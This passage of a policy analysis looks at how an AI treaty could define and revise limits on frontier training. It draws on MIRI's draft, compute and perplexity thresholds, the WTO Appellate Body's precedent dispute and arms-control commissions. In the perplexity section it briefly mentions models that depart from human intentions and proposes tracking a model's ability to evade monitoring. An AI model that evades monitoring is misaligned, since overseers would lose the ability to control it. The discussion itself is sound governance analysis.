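The agreement's article on procedure lists the parts that the Technical Body may propose to change. The list omits the article on restricted research, even though that article lets the Technical Body revise the research categories by this same procedure. A lawyer could therefore argue that routine changes to the categories are invalid and that only the thirty-day emergency power applies. The omission is probably a mistake, because the matching list in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the research article. But someone would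 have to rule on it, and longer agreements have more places for such mistakes.

Scher and colleagues defend the veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it can also block tightening. A training limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, so the Council may need to lower it just to keep its effect, and either government could refuse. The Director-General could then lower it for thirty days, but there is no rule on whether the same emergency order may be reissued after it expires.

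The version on the book's website avoids this deadlock. Its council has 15 members, who decide by majority if they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, and a conference of all the parties adopts and revises the annexes. Neither Washington nor Beijing could block a lower limit alone. But it is hard to imagine either of them signing such an agreement, which may be why the later paper concentrates power in these two countries, whose participation is essential.

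### Restrict first, define the exit later

Diplomats sometimes postpone the details of an agreement. They first negotiate a framework convention, which commits states to a goal and to working together, and later add binding limits in protocols. The usual model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Governments were not yet sure enough of the science to accept specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, so they mainly promised research. Two years later, they agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol.

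Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that AI moves too fast for this order and proposes reversing it. States would accept a limit on training at once and decide later what would justify raising it. That later decision has received little attention. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none that specified what must be achieved before the treaty ends. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

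Finke grades possible exit conditions on criteria including how accurately they track the risk and how easily everyone can verify them. These two criteria tend to conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but gives almost no indication of whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk much better, but governments could argue indefinitely about whether there has been enough of it. MIRI's suggested conditions, such as an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, are hard to verify for the same reason.

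Under Finke's proposal, the agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The MIRI draft has no end date. It requires a departing country to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

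Finke's version would be easier to sign but more fragile, because a government that wanted the limit gone might only need to reject every proposed condition until the five years were up.

### Twelve years on one definition

Insisting on a definition before anything else carries risks, as does postponing one. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and have repeatedly stalled over how to define them. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That could include missile defences that navies have used for decades. A Chinese position paper of 2018 listed much narrower characteristics, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it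 would restrict them very little.

In 2023 governments asked their expert group to work out the elements of an agreement by consensus, in time for a review conference in late 2026. By 2025 the group was negotiating over a "working characterisation" fairly close to the American wording. Calling it that let delegations discuss the text without accepting it as a legal definition. The 2026 talks also ended without a treaty, and in the last week of November Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating one.

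The definition is only one reason the talks have lasted twelve years. The group works by consensus, so any government can block it, and some of the countries developing these weapons don't want a treaty. An unsettled definition gives them a respectable reason to keep talking. Drafters of an AI red line should expect the same from any government that wants to delay it.

The same Convention also produced a definition that worked. Its protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. The definition was possible because it was narrow: the drafters did not have to define lasers in general, or blindness as a side effect of other lasers. Scher and colleagues note that this wording doesn't stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, which is acceptable for a laser but not, in their view, for superintelligence.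 An AI agreement meant to prevent accidents can't be nearly as narrow.

### A limit on perplexity

A more recent proposal is to measure the model itself instead of the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits are capability thresholds rather than red lines. They would evolve, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

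The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier in the month. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing. If the model gives probability p_i to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

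A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. A lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and researchers use the two interchangeably. Developers can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and divide it up the same way, so a shared limit would need an annex specifying both.

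Perplexity addresses the main weakness of a limit on computing power. If a developer finds a better algorithm and trains a stronger model with it, perplexity usually falls even if the FLOP count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

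Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

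Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

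Kaplan works for a competitor and relies on that company's own scores, but the GPT-4.5 example is still a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone. MIRI's limit would partly avoid this problem because the draft counts reinforcement learning as training. An agreement could use both limits, with the loss limit catching more efficient pretraining and MIRI's catching heavy reinforcement learning. It would still miss a developer who made reinforcement learning more efficient, and each extra measure gives negotiators something else to disagree about.

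### If the number is wrong

Full specification has advantages. A developer can calculate a training run's FLOP before spending any money on it. American and Chinese inspectors who distrust each other can check the same total, and Scher and colleagues value numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over what words mean. A government also knows what it is ratifying, although the MIRI draft weakens this assurance because the Director-General could lower the limit overnight and most members would have no vote on amendments.

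An exact number can also make a guess look more certain than it is. Scher and colleagues say their thresholds are best guesses, but if a treaty set the limit at 10^24, a training run just below it would be legal and one just above it would be a breach, even though no one could tell the two models apart.

The organisers of the Global Call use GPT-2 to show how such a guess can go wrong. OpenAI withheld the full version of this language model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. The organisers now think that a ban on models at the level of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, though they consider OpenAI's caution very reasonable given what anyone knew then. If governments had shared the worry and banned training above 10^22 FLOP, comfortably more than GPT-2 had needed, GPT-3 would have been illegal because its training took about 3 ×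 10^23 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, GPT-3 would need approval.

MIRI's researchers could reply that governments can raise a limit that is too low, while a limit that is too high might let through a system that nobody can stop. If the danger is as great as they believe, this is a strong argument for starting low. But it leaves out the organisers' worry that a government that has enforced one pointless ban may be slower to accept the next.

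The first limit on computing power will probably be wrong, so the rule for what happens when governments can't agree on a new one may matter more than the limit itself. Under the MIRI draft, the old limit stays in force, which is safe if it was too low but dangerous if better algorithms have made it too high. Under Finke's proposal, the whole agreement can lapse. Drafters could instead have the limit fall each year unless the parties vote to keep it, so that whoever wants more computing power would have to get the others to agree.

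## Precedent from a standing court: the WTO Appellate Body

A permanent court could keep a red line up to date when governments can't agree on a new text. World trade is the most thorough test of that idea. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules for more than 160 members, opened in 1995 with a standing appeals court called the Appellate Body. Its seven members sat in groups of three and issued 146 decisions. Lower panels came to treat these as precedent, although no treaty required it. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear an appeal.

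### How a ruling becomes binding

When one government thinks another has broken WTO rules and talks fail, it can ask for a panel, usually three trade specialists picked for the case. The panel establishes the facts, interprets the agreements and writes a report. Either side may appeal on points of law, and the Appellate Body may uphold, modify or reverse the panel's conclusions. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, then adopts the report unless every member objects. Adoption is practically automatic because the winner would have to object too. If the loser doesn't change its law, the committee can let the winner retaliate (Hart and Murrill, 2021, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*).

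Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), any party to a dispute, including the loser, could veto a report. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, quotes a 1988 European submission which said that the veto let the loser judge its own case, but that removing it could leave the loser with obligations it had never accepted. The negotiators tried to solve this by ending governments' veto over reports while giving them, acting together, the "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations under article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement. Adopting an interpretation takes a three-quarters majority and, for the main trade agreements, a recommendation from the council responsible for the agreement.

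In the WTO's first thirty years, the members did not adopt a single interpretation this way. Under GATT, a government that disliked a panel's reading could block it by objecting. At the WTO it has to start a separate procedure, propose its own reading and win over nearly every other member, because members prefer consensus to voting. Andrew Stoler, who negotiated for the United States, recalls that Washington wanted article IX to be unusable because it feared that developing countries would use it to undo parts of the agreements. So in practice the panels and the Appellate Body did nearly all the interpreting.

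### From "legitimate expectations" to "cogent reasons"

The Appellate Body started cautiously. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), it held that adopted panel reports create "legitimate expectations" among members, so later panels should take them into account where relevant. But it also held that the reports bind only the parties to the dispute, and that only the members can give a definitive interpretation. In 2001 it applied the same view to its own reports.

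*Chronicle of a crisis foretold* (Miranda and Sánchez Miranda, 2023) traces how the Appellate Body grew firmer about precedent. In 2004 it wrote that it would expect panels to follow its earlier conclusions, especially where the issues were the same. Four years later, in *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, it reversed a panel that had declined to follow its rulings on a method of calculating import duties. It held that, "absent cogent reasons", an adjudicator should answer the same legal question the same way in a later case. It based this on WTO members' stated aim of giving the trading system security and predictability.

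The Appellate Body never defined a cogent reason. A panel suggested four in 2014:

- the members have adopted a different interpretation under article IX:2;
- the earlier reading has proved unworkable in some circumstances;
- it conflicts with another provision that nobody had raised;
- it rests on a factual mistake.

The United States had argued in that case that the earlier reading was simply wrong in law, which was not on the list.

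Miranda and Sánchez Miranda cite a dataset by Jeffrey Kucik and Sergio Puig which found that, when the Appellate Body applied a precedent, it followed it 77 per cent of the time, extended it 10 per cent of the time, and narrowed or distinguished it 13 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the Appellate Body had a strong habit of following precedent, but it doesn't show that the habit was bad, since the earlier rulings may usually have been right. Judging the habit would require examining the rulings it preserved.

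### Zeroing

A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. If this injures a domestic industry, the importing country may charge an anti-dumping duty no larger than the margin of dumping. Suppose the home price is $100 and a company exports three units at different prices:

| Unit | Home price | Export price | Difference | Difference with zeroing |
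|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 120 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 0 | 20 |

If the authorities add up the differences, unit C cancels out unit A and there is no dumping. If they zero, they count negative differences as zero, find $20 of dumping on $300 of exports, and can charge a duty of about 6.7 per cent. Supporters of zeroing say a high price for one customer shouldn't hide dumping to another. Opponents say it creates dumping out of ordinary price variation.

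The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement doesn't mention zeroing by name. In *EC – Bed Linen* (2001), the Appellate Body found that the agreement forbade it in one kind of calculation. Over the next eight years it extended the ban to other calculations and to the periodic reviews in which American officials set the final duty. In 2016 it ruled out zeroing even under a provision for exporters who target particular buyers, regions or periods, although one of the three judges disagreed.

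The agreement also has an unusual clause on deference. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must accept a government's measure that rests on any of them. The United States argued that zeroing was such a case. The Appellate Body replied each time that the text, properly interpreted, allowed only one answer. The drafters of an AI treaty might include a similar clause to reassure governments about how the court will read vague words, but the court would also decide when the clause applies.

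The European Communities, Canada and the United States all thought in 2001 that the agreement permitted zeroing, yet they never tried to overrule *Bed Linen* together. According to Lamp, the Europeans were comfortable with judges developing the law and promised to review their other duties. Canada decided that its timber exporters would gain more from the ruling than its steel industry would lose. The Americans refused to bargain again for a right they believed they had already secured in the original negotiations. When the United States did propose an amendment to allow zeroing in 2007, governments that benefited from the ban saw no reason to give it up, and one Canadian negotiator told Lamp that Canada already had the ban "in our pocket".

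### "Public body"

The second example is closer to the problem of defining human control. WTO rules let a country charge extra duties on subsidised imports, and a subsidy has to come from "a government or any public body". The rules don't define a public body. Investigators had traditionally counted companies that the state controlled through majority ownership as public bodies. If a state-owned mill sold cheap steel to a pipe maker, the mill could count as a public body and the cheap steel as a subsidy.

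China challenged this approach, and in 2011 the Appellate Body held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda object that most of the functions listed in the same article, such as lending money or selling goods, need no such authority. On their reading, the ruling put the subsidies that matter most, those from state-owned companies, largely out of reach. The agreement does use "government" as shorthand for both governments and public bodies, which gives the ruling some support in the text but doesn't settle what the two have in common.

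In 2014 the Appellate Body kept the definition but added that a government's "meaningful control" over a company may be evidence that the company has governmental authority. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda see this as an indirect return to the old control test. In 2019 one of the three judges in another case wrote separately that the 2011 definition was the "original mistake". The judge complained that later decisions had treated its wording as essential while adding criteria that undermined it, causing confusion.

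The same thing could happen with the overnight agent. A tribunal might first hold that human control requires a person who can observe the agent. If that proved too strict for routine maintenance, the tribunal might keep the definition but accept other evidence of control, such as a working off switch. After three or four cases, developers would have a definition and a set of exceptions that nobody had reconciled with it.

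### The American objections and the defence

The US government set out its case against precedent in *U.S. Statements at the December 18, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018), published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative. It argued that treating a ruling as controlling in later disputes turns it into an authoritative interpretation, which article IX:2 reserves for WTO members. Only a few governments take part in most disputes, and a report that passes unless everyone objects doesn't have everyone's consent. The statement also argued that if panels must follow the first ruling on a question, they will have to repeat its errors, and the first answer can't be expected to be the best one. The US did not object to panels using earlier reasoning that they found persuasive.

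USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) also complained that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, reviewed questions of fact, and gave opinions on issues it didn't need to decide. The report criticized its interpretation of "public body" and its ban on zeroing, and argued that Americans could not legitimately be subject to a rule that "three individuals sitting in Geneva" imposed without their government's agreement.

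The best-known defence comes from James Bacchus, a former chairman of the Appellate Body, and Simon Lester, in a paper for the Cato Institute. They argue that "cogent reasons" only restated the existing practice. A panel that departs from an earlier ruling will explain why anyway, because it wants its own ruling to survive an appeal, so they see the difference between the cogent reasons test and the American test of persuasiveness as mostly semantic. They also ask how rulings could stay predictable if two groups of three judges gave the same words different meanings. They think the United States was really objecting to losing cases on anti-dumping duties, subsidies and emergency tariffs.

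They are probably right about the motive. American lawyers continued to cite earlier rulings when it suited them. The United States had also helped make article IX:2 so hard to use, and in 1999 it blocked a European attempt to use the article on another question. The complaint could still be correct even if it was self-interested. The argument that the two tests are much the same is weaker. Under the American test, a panel that found an earlier ruling unpersuasive could simply say so, while under the test of cogent reasons it was unclear whether a legal error was enough to justify departing from the ruling.

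It is harder to say whether the members wanted consistency. Most of the governments that spoke about *Bed Linen* welcomed it, and the Europeans applied it to duties that nobody had challenged, which they were not legally required to do. The members had also written "security and predictability" into the rules on disputes. Yet in 2019 Australia and Japan, both supporters of the court, proposed a declaration that its interpretations do not constitute a precedent. Governments seem to have wanted predictable rulings without being bound by bad ones.

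Miranda and Sánchez Miranda think this was impossible under the Appellate Body's version of precedent, which they consider stricter than that of national courts. The US Supreme Court can overrule itself if it finds a special justification, such as a rule that has proved unworkable. In Mexico, as they described it in 2023, an interpretation generally became binding only after five consistent rulings in a row or a vote of eight of the eleven Supreme Court judges. At the WTO, one ruling by three people was enough, and the Appellate Body had no accepted way to admit a mistake.

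"Impossible" is a bit strong, since no rule stopped the Appellate Body from reversing itself, as Bacchus and Lester say. But it had told panels to follow its rulings for the sake of predictability, so an open reversal would have been awkward. Judges in that position could be expected to retreat without saying so, as they did on "public body". Frieder Roessler, a trade lawyer, found several other unacknowledged changes in the case law.

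### Appeals to an empty court

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States began using this power in 2011, when the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the American judge Jennifer Hillman. It opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing "abstract discussions" in his decisions. The first Trump administration then blocked every replacement as terms ran out, and on 11 December 2019 the court fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

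Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The Dispute Settlement Body then can't adopt the panel's report or authorise retaliation, so the loser has more or less recovered the veto it had under GATT. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States also did this in February 2026, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act.

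Some governments have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in April 2020. Participants send appeals in disputes with each other to three arbitrators and promise not to appeal to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. The 19 original participants, counting the European Union as one, included China, Brazil and Canada. Japan joined later, but the United States has stayed out. The arrangement's rules address some of the American complaints by setting a 90-day limit and requiring arbitrators to decide only what is necessary to resolve the dispute.

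Its first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The arbitrators finished within 90 days and wrote 39 pages. They also departed from Appellate Body precedent on the deference clause. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) points out that their justification was consistent with arguments the United States had made in the zeroing cases. So appeal judges could openly depart from precedent without the system collapsing, although the United States was no longer taking part by then.

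Attempts to revive the court itself have failed. WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for reforming dispute settlement, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) shows no reported progress between December 2024 and September 2026. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again and cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 in which it says the Appellate Body broke the rules, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel to examine new American tariffs. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

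### Letting governments overrule the judges

Scholars disagree about how much any single line of cases contributed to the collapse. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda call it simplistic to blame zeroing, while Lamp doubts that the United States would have become so hostile without it. Either way, the United States could block appointments alone but needed the support of nearly all other members to overrule a judgment. An AI treaty should therefore make it easier for governments to correct the tribunal than to shut it down.

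In the 1980s, GATT negotiators considered a compromise called "consensus minus two", under which all the governments except the two in dispute would decide whether to adopt a report. Critics worried that a losing government would get a friendly government to object on its behalf, and that the governments left to decide would know the least about the case. A WTO reform text of February 2024 would let a working group of members recommend that the Dispute Settlement Body declare an interpretation unpersuasive for future cases. This would avoid one of the main obstacles under article IX:2, which was getting members to agree on a replacement.

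The parties to an AI treaty could vote within a year of each ruling on whether it should guide later cases. The ruling would bind the countries in the dispute whatever the outcome of the vote. An early vote would come before many governments and companies had built their plans around the ruling, as they did with zeroing. However, countries with large AI companies could organise against every strict ruling. The treaty could therefore require a larger majority to discard a strict ruling than a lenient one, although those countries might then refuse to join.

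Governments can also guide judges before a dispute arises, but the WTO's experience is discouraging. In 2012 the Appellate Body surprised members by treating a decision by a technical committee on product standards as an agreement between them about what the treaty meant. Delegates to other committees began to argue over disclaimers, and a working group on anti-dumping practice stopped producing recommendations. Officials could later revive its discussions only by promising never to write anything down. An AI treaty will need technical committees to say how to test a model or monitor an agent, so it should specify from the start what legal weight their papers have.

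### Narrow rulings and open reversals

One of the Appellate Body's avoidable mistakes was answering a question it didn't need to answer. In a 2011 dispute over European duties on Chinese screws and bolts, it added that the special method for calculating normal prices in China would expire in 2016. Miranda and Sánchez Miranda point out that the issue was already highly contentious and bound to come before the Appellate Body again. China did bring a case about it after the 2016 date, then let it lapse. A narrow ruling of the kind Schauer recommends would have avoided the mistake, and the interim arrangement shows that drafters can require such rulings in the text.

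To make reversals easier, Miranda and Sánchez Miranda propose defining "cogent reasons", requiring judges to say when they depart from precedent, and encouraging separate opinions. All three would suit an AI tribunal. The definition should include legal error, and probably changes in technology that make an earlier ruling obsolete. Mexico's requirement of five consistent rulings would work badly with only a handful of frontier developers. A tribunal could instead treat a single ruling as binding only if a large majority of its judges supported it.

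### One state that nobody can do without

The Appellate Body might have kept working if its rules had let judges stay in office until governments replaced them, or had let a majority of governments appoint them. Pan argues in *Breaking the impasse of appointing members of the WTO Appellate Body* that WTO members could already lawfully appoint judges by majority vote, but they have not tried it. An AI treaty could also make a first-level decision final if nobody is available to hear the appeal. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final.

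None of this would force the United States to obey. A government that loses its veto can ignore the rulings or leave, and an AI tribunal without American or Chinese participation would have no authority over most of the leading AI companies. Finality rules would still be useful, because a government that defied a ruling would have to do so openly instead of appealing to a court that it had disabled. But the embarrassment of open defiance probably would not stop a government that thought its lead in AI was at stake.

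Trade also gives a court room to make and correct mistakes. WTO members have started more than 640 disputes, enough for judges to see a question from several sides. An AI tribunal might see only a few cases in a decade. It could issue a ruling with problems like those of the first "public body" ruling and never hear the later cases that would expose them. Most trade injuries are also financial. The WTO usually tells the losing member to change the offending law in future, and an exporter can survive a few years of unfair duties while the dispute is resolved.

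Because of this, a country can usually keep a disputed duty in force throughout the case and any appeal. The same default would be dangerous for an AI model that may have crossed a red line, since its developer could keep running it until the last appeal ended. An AI tribunal would need the power to order the model offline on the day the case begins, and the order would have to stay in force even if governments stopped appointing judges.

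## Commissions and conferences that clarify arms control treaties

Governments have rarely let courts interpret arms control treaties. Under treaties between two nuclear powers, a small commission of officials from both sides usually settles unclear points by agreement, in private. Under treaties with many members, a conference of all the parties can adopt an interpretation, by vote if necessary. Neither system has judges who could overreach, so governments have less reason to shut the body down, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body. But a commission cannot act unless both sides agree, and a state that loses a conference vote may ignore the result.

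### A radar at a missile range

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. Both kept their defences against aircraft, and a good enough air-defence system might also shoot down missiles. Article VI therefore banned testing air-defence missiles, launchers or radars "in an ABM mode", but the negotiators never agreed on what the phrase meant.

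The United States announced its own definition of "tested in an ABM mode" on 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the ABM Treaty was signed. It would count a radar as tested in that mode if, for example, the radar took measurements during a test of an ABM interceptor at the same test range. It exempted radars used for range safety or for recording test data. The Soviet Union did not consider itself bound by this definition.

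In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles as they came down at the Sary Shagan test range. The Soviets might have been turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, or only using a convenient radar to record the missiles' paths.

The United States took the question to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had created for such cases. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains testimony from two of the American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim. The US President decided which questions to raise, and the two sides talked until they agreed or gave up. The Soviets denied testing the SA-5 in an ABM mode, and the activity stopped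 soon afterward.

The phrase "tested in an ABM mode" had no agreed definition until 1 November 1978, when the commissioners initialled an Agreed Statement. Under the statement, a radar was tested in an ABM mode if it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or if it tracked a strategic missile while an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor. Tracking a missile was not enough by itself. The definition was narrower than the American one of 1972, but the two sides also promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same range at the same time, and not to use air-defence radars to record the flight of strategic missiles. These promises covered most of what the Americans had complained about without requiring either side to call it a violation.

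*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) added details about radars that only record test data. The rules for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, depended on the radar's "potential", its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. A radar with a potential above three million was allowed only at an agreed ABM test range. A radar that emitted an average of 10 kilowatts through a 300-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. If a missile merely passed through the field of view of a radar that was doing another job, this did not count as tracking. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* gave the matching Soviet text, and both commissioners referred any further ambiguity back to the commission.

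The Americans again saw air-defence radars operating during missile tests, which created more ambiguity. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), each side agreed not to launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a launch, that side could use the range's air defences but had to explain the event to the other side within thirty days.

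Some disagreements outlasted both texts. In February 1990 the US government was still accusing the Soviet Union of a probable violation under the American definition of 1972, while acknowledging that it knew of no breach of the definition agreed in 1978. The treaty allowed defences against short-range missiles, but the two sides did not agree until 1997 on which target missiles were "strategic". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the 1997 agreements exempted interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. Each country still had to judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied. The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

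Graybeal told the senators that exact limits on "ABM mode" could lead the other side to design around them, while general language made it easier to challenge suspicious behaviour. But he also thought a treaty could not last without agreed definitions of what it limited. In 1978 the commissioners defined "ABM mode" and added separate promises that were easier to check.

### Weather shelters and an inland radar

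The commission worked best when both sides could see the same facts and one of them could give way without losing much. From 1973, American crews working on missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Soviets complained that this was deliberate concealment, which the companion agreement on offensive missiles prohibited if it impeded verification. The Americans answered that the shelters kept out the weather. They cut the size by almost half in 1977, still insisting that they had done nothing wrong, and stopped using the shelters in 1979. The two governments then agreed in the SALT II treaty not to use shelters over silos if the shelters impeded verification.

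The commission did worse with limits that one side had refused to accept. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the Soviets had declined to define "heavy". The Americans announced their own definition, and the Soviets then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. When the United States raised this in 1975, the commission could not produce an agreed definition, and the two sides settled on one later, in the SALT II negotiations.

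The commission also couldn't make either side tell the truth. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. The Soviets told the commission that it was for tracking objects in space, which was legal anywhere. The commission had nobody who could rule on the evidence, so the argument continued until Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

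### What two commissioners could rewrite

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave its commission some power to change its text. According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the US government's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the commission could change the treaty's protocol and annexes, which contained the detailed procedures, but only if this did not affect substantive rights or obligations. It could also negotiate amendments to the treaty itself, but these needed the consent of the US Senate, so the commission could not undo on its own what the Senate had approved.

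Most of the results were extremely technical. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1 On Procedures for Conducting Demonstrations of Recording Media* (2012) dealt with equipment for playing back data from missile tests. Agreement Number 6, from October 2015, changed one sentence of the protocol itself, giving the two sides 120 days from the start of each year to hold their annual discussion about exchanging such data.

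The line between procedure and substance was less obvious in Agreement Number 5, from 2014. When Russian inspectors viewed the warheads on an American Trident II missile, a cover blocked part of their view. The agreement required the Americans to measure twice how far the top of the cover stood above the top of the third-stage motor. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover, or of 24 centimetres for the other. This was a small new obligation for the United States. In practice, the two commissioners decided together what counted as substantive.

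The commission depended on relations between the two governments. The two extended New START by five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the 23-centimetre figure lapsed with it because the commission's agreements ran only for the life of the treaty.

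### The Moscow theatre gas

All 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention sit in a conference that meets at least once a year in The Hague, because a treaty with that many members can't work by private agreement between two commissioners.

In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that knocked out many of the people inside, then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the aerosol. The Russian health minister said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid that acts on the central nervous system.

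The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. One permitted purpose is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Freeing hostages is plainly law enforcement. Tear gas meets the Convention's definition of a riot control agent because it irritates the senses and its effects soon wear off. An opioid aerosol does not meet that definition, but the word "including" suggests that the police may sometimes use chemicals other than riot control agents. The difficult question was whether an opioid aerosol was a type of chemical consistent with law enforcement.

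The parties answered the question nineteen years later. On 1 December 2021, the conference of the OPCW, which administers the Convention, adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*. The conference decided that such use is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It relied on advice from the OPCW's scientific board that these chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. The aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the police need it to work fast.

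The decision covers only aerosols and does not address medicine or any other permitted purpose. The conference based its interpretation on the current state of science and asked the board to keep reviewing the subject, so the question might be reopened if a much safer drug were developed.

The decision passed by 85 votes to 10. Russia voted against it, arguing that the Convention allowed law enforcement without excluding this class of chemicals, and that the majority was therefore adding a prohibition the parties had never ratified.

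### Adding Novichok to the list

Two years earlier the same conference had dealt with another Russian case by changing the Convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals in its annex. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The schedules did not include Novichok agents at the time.

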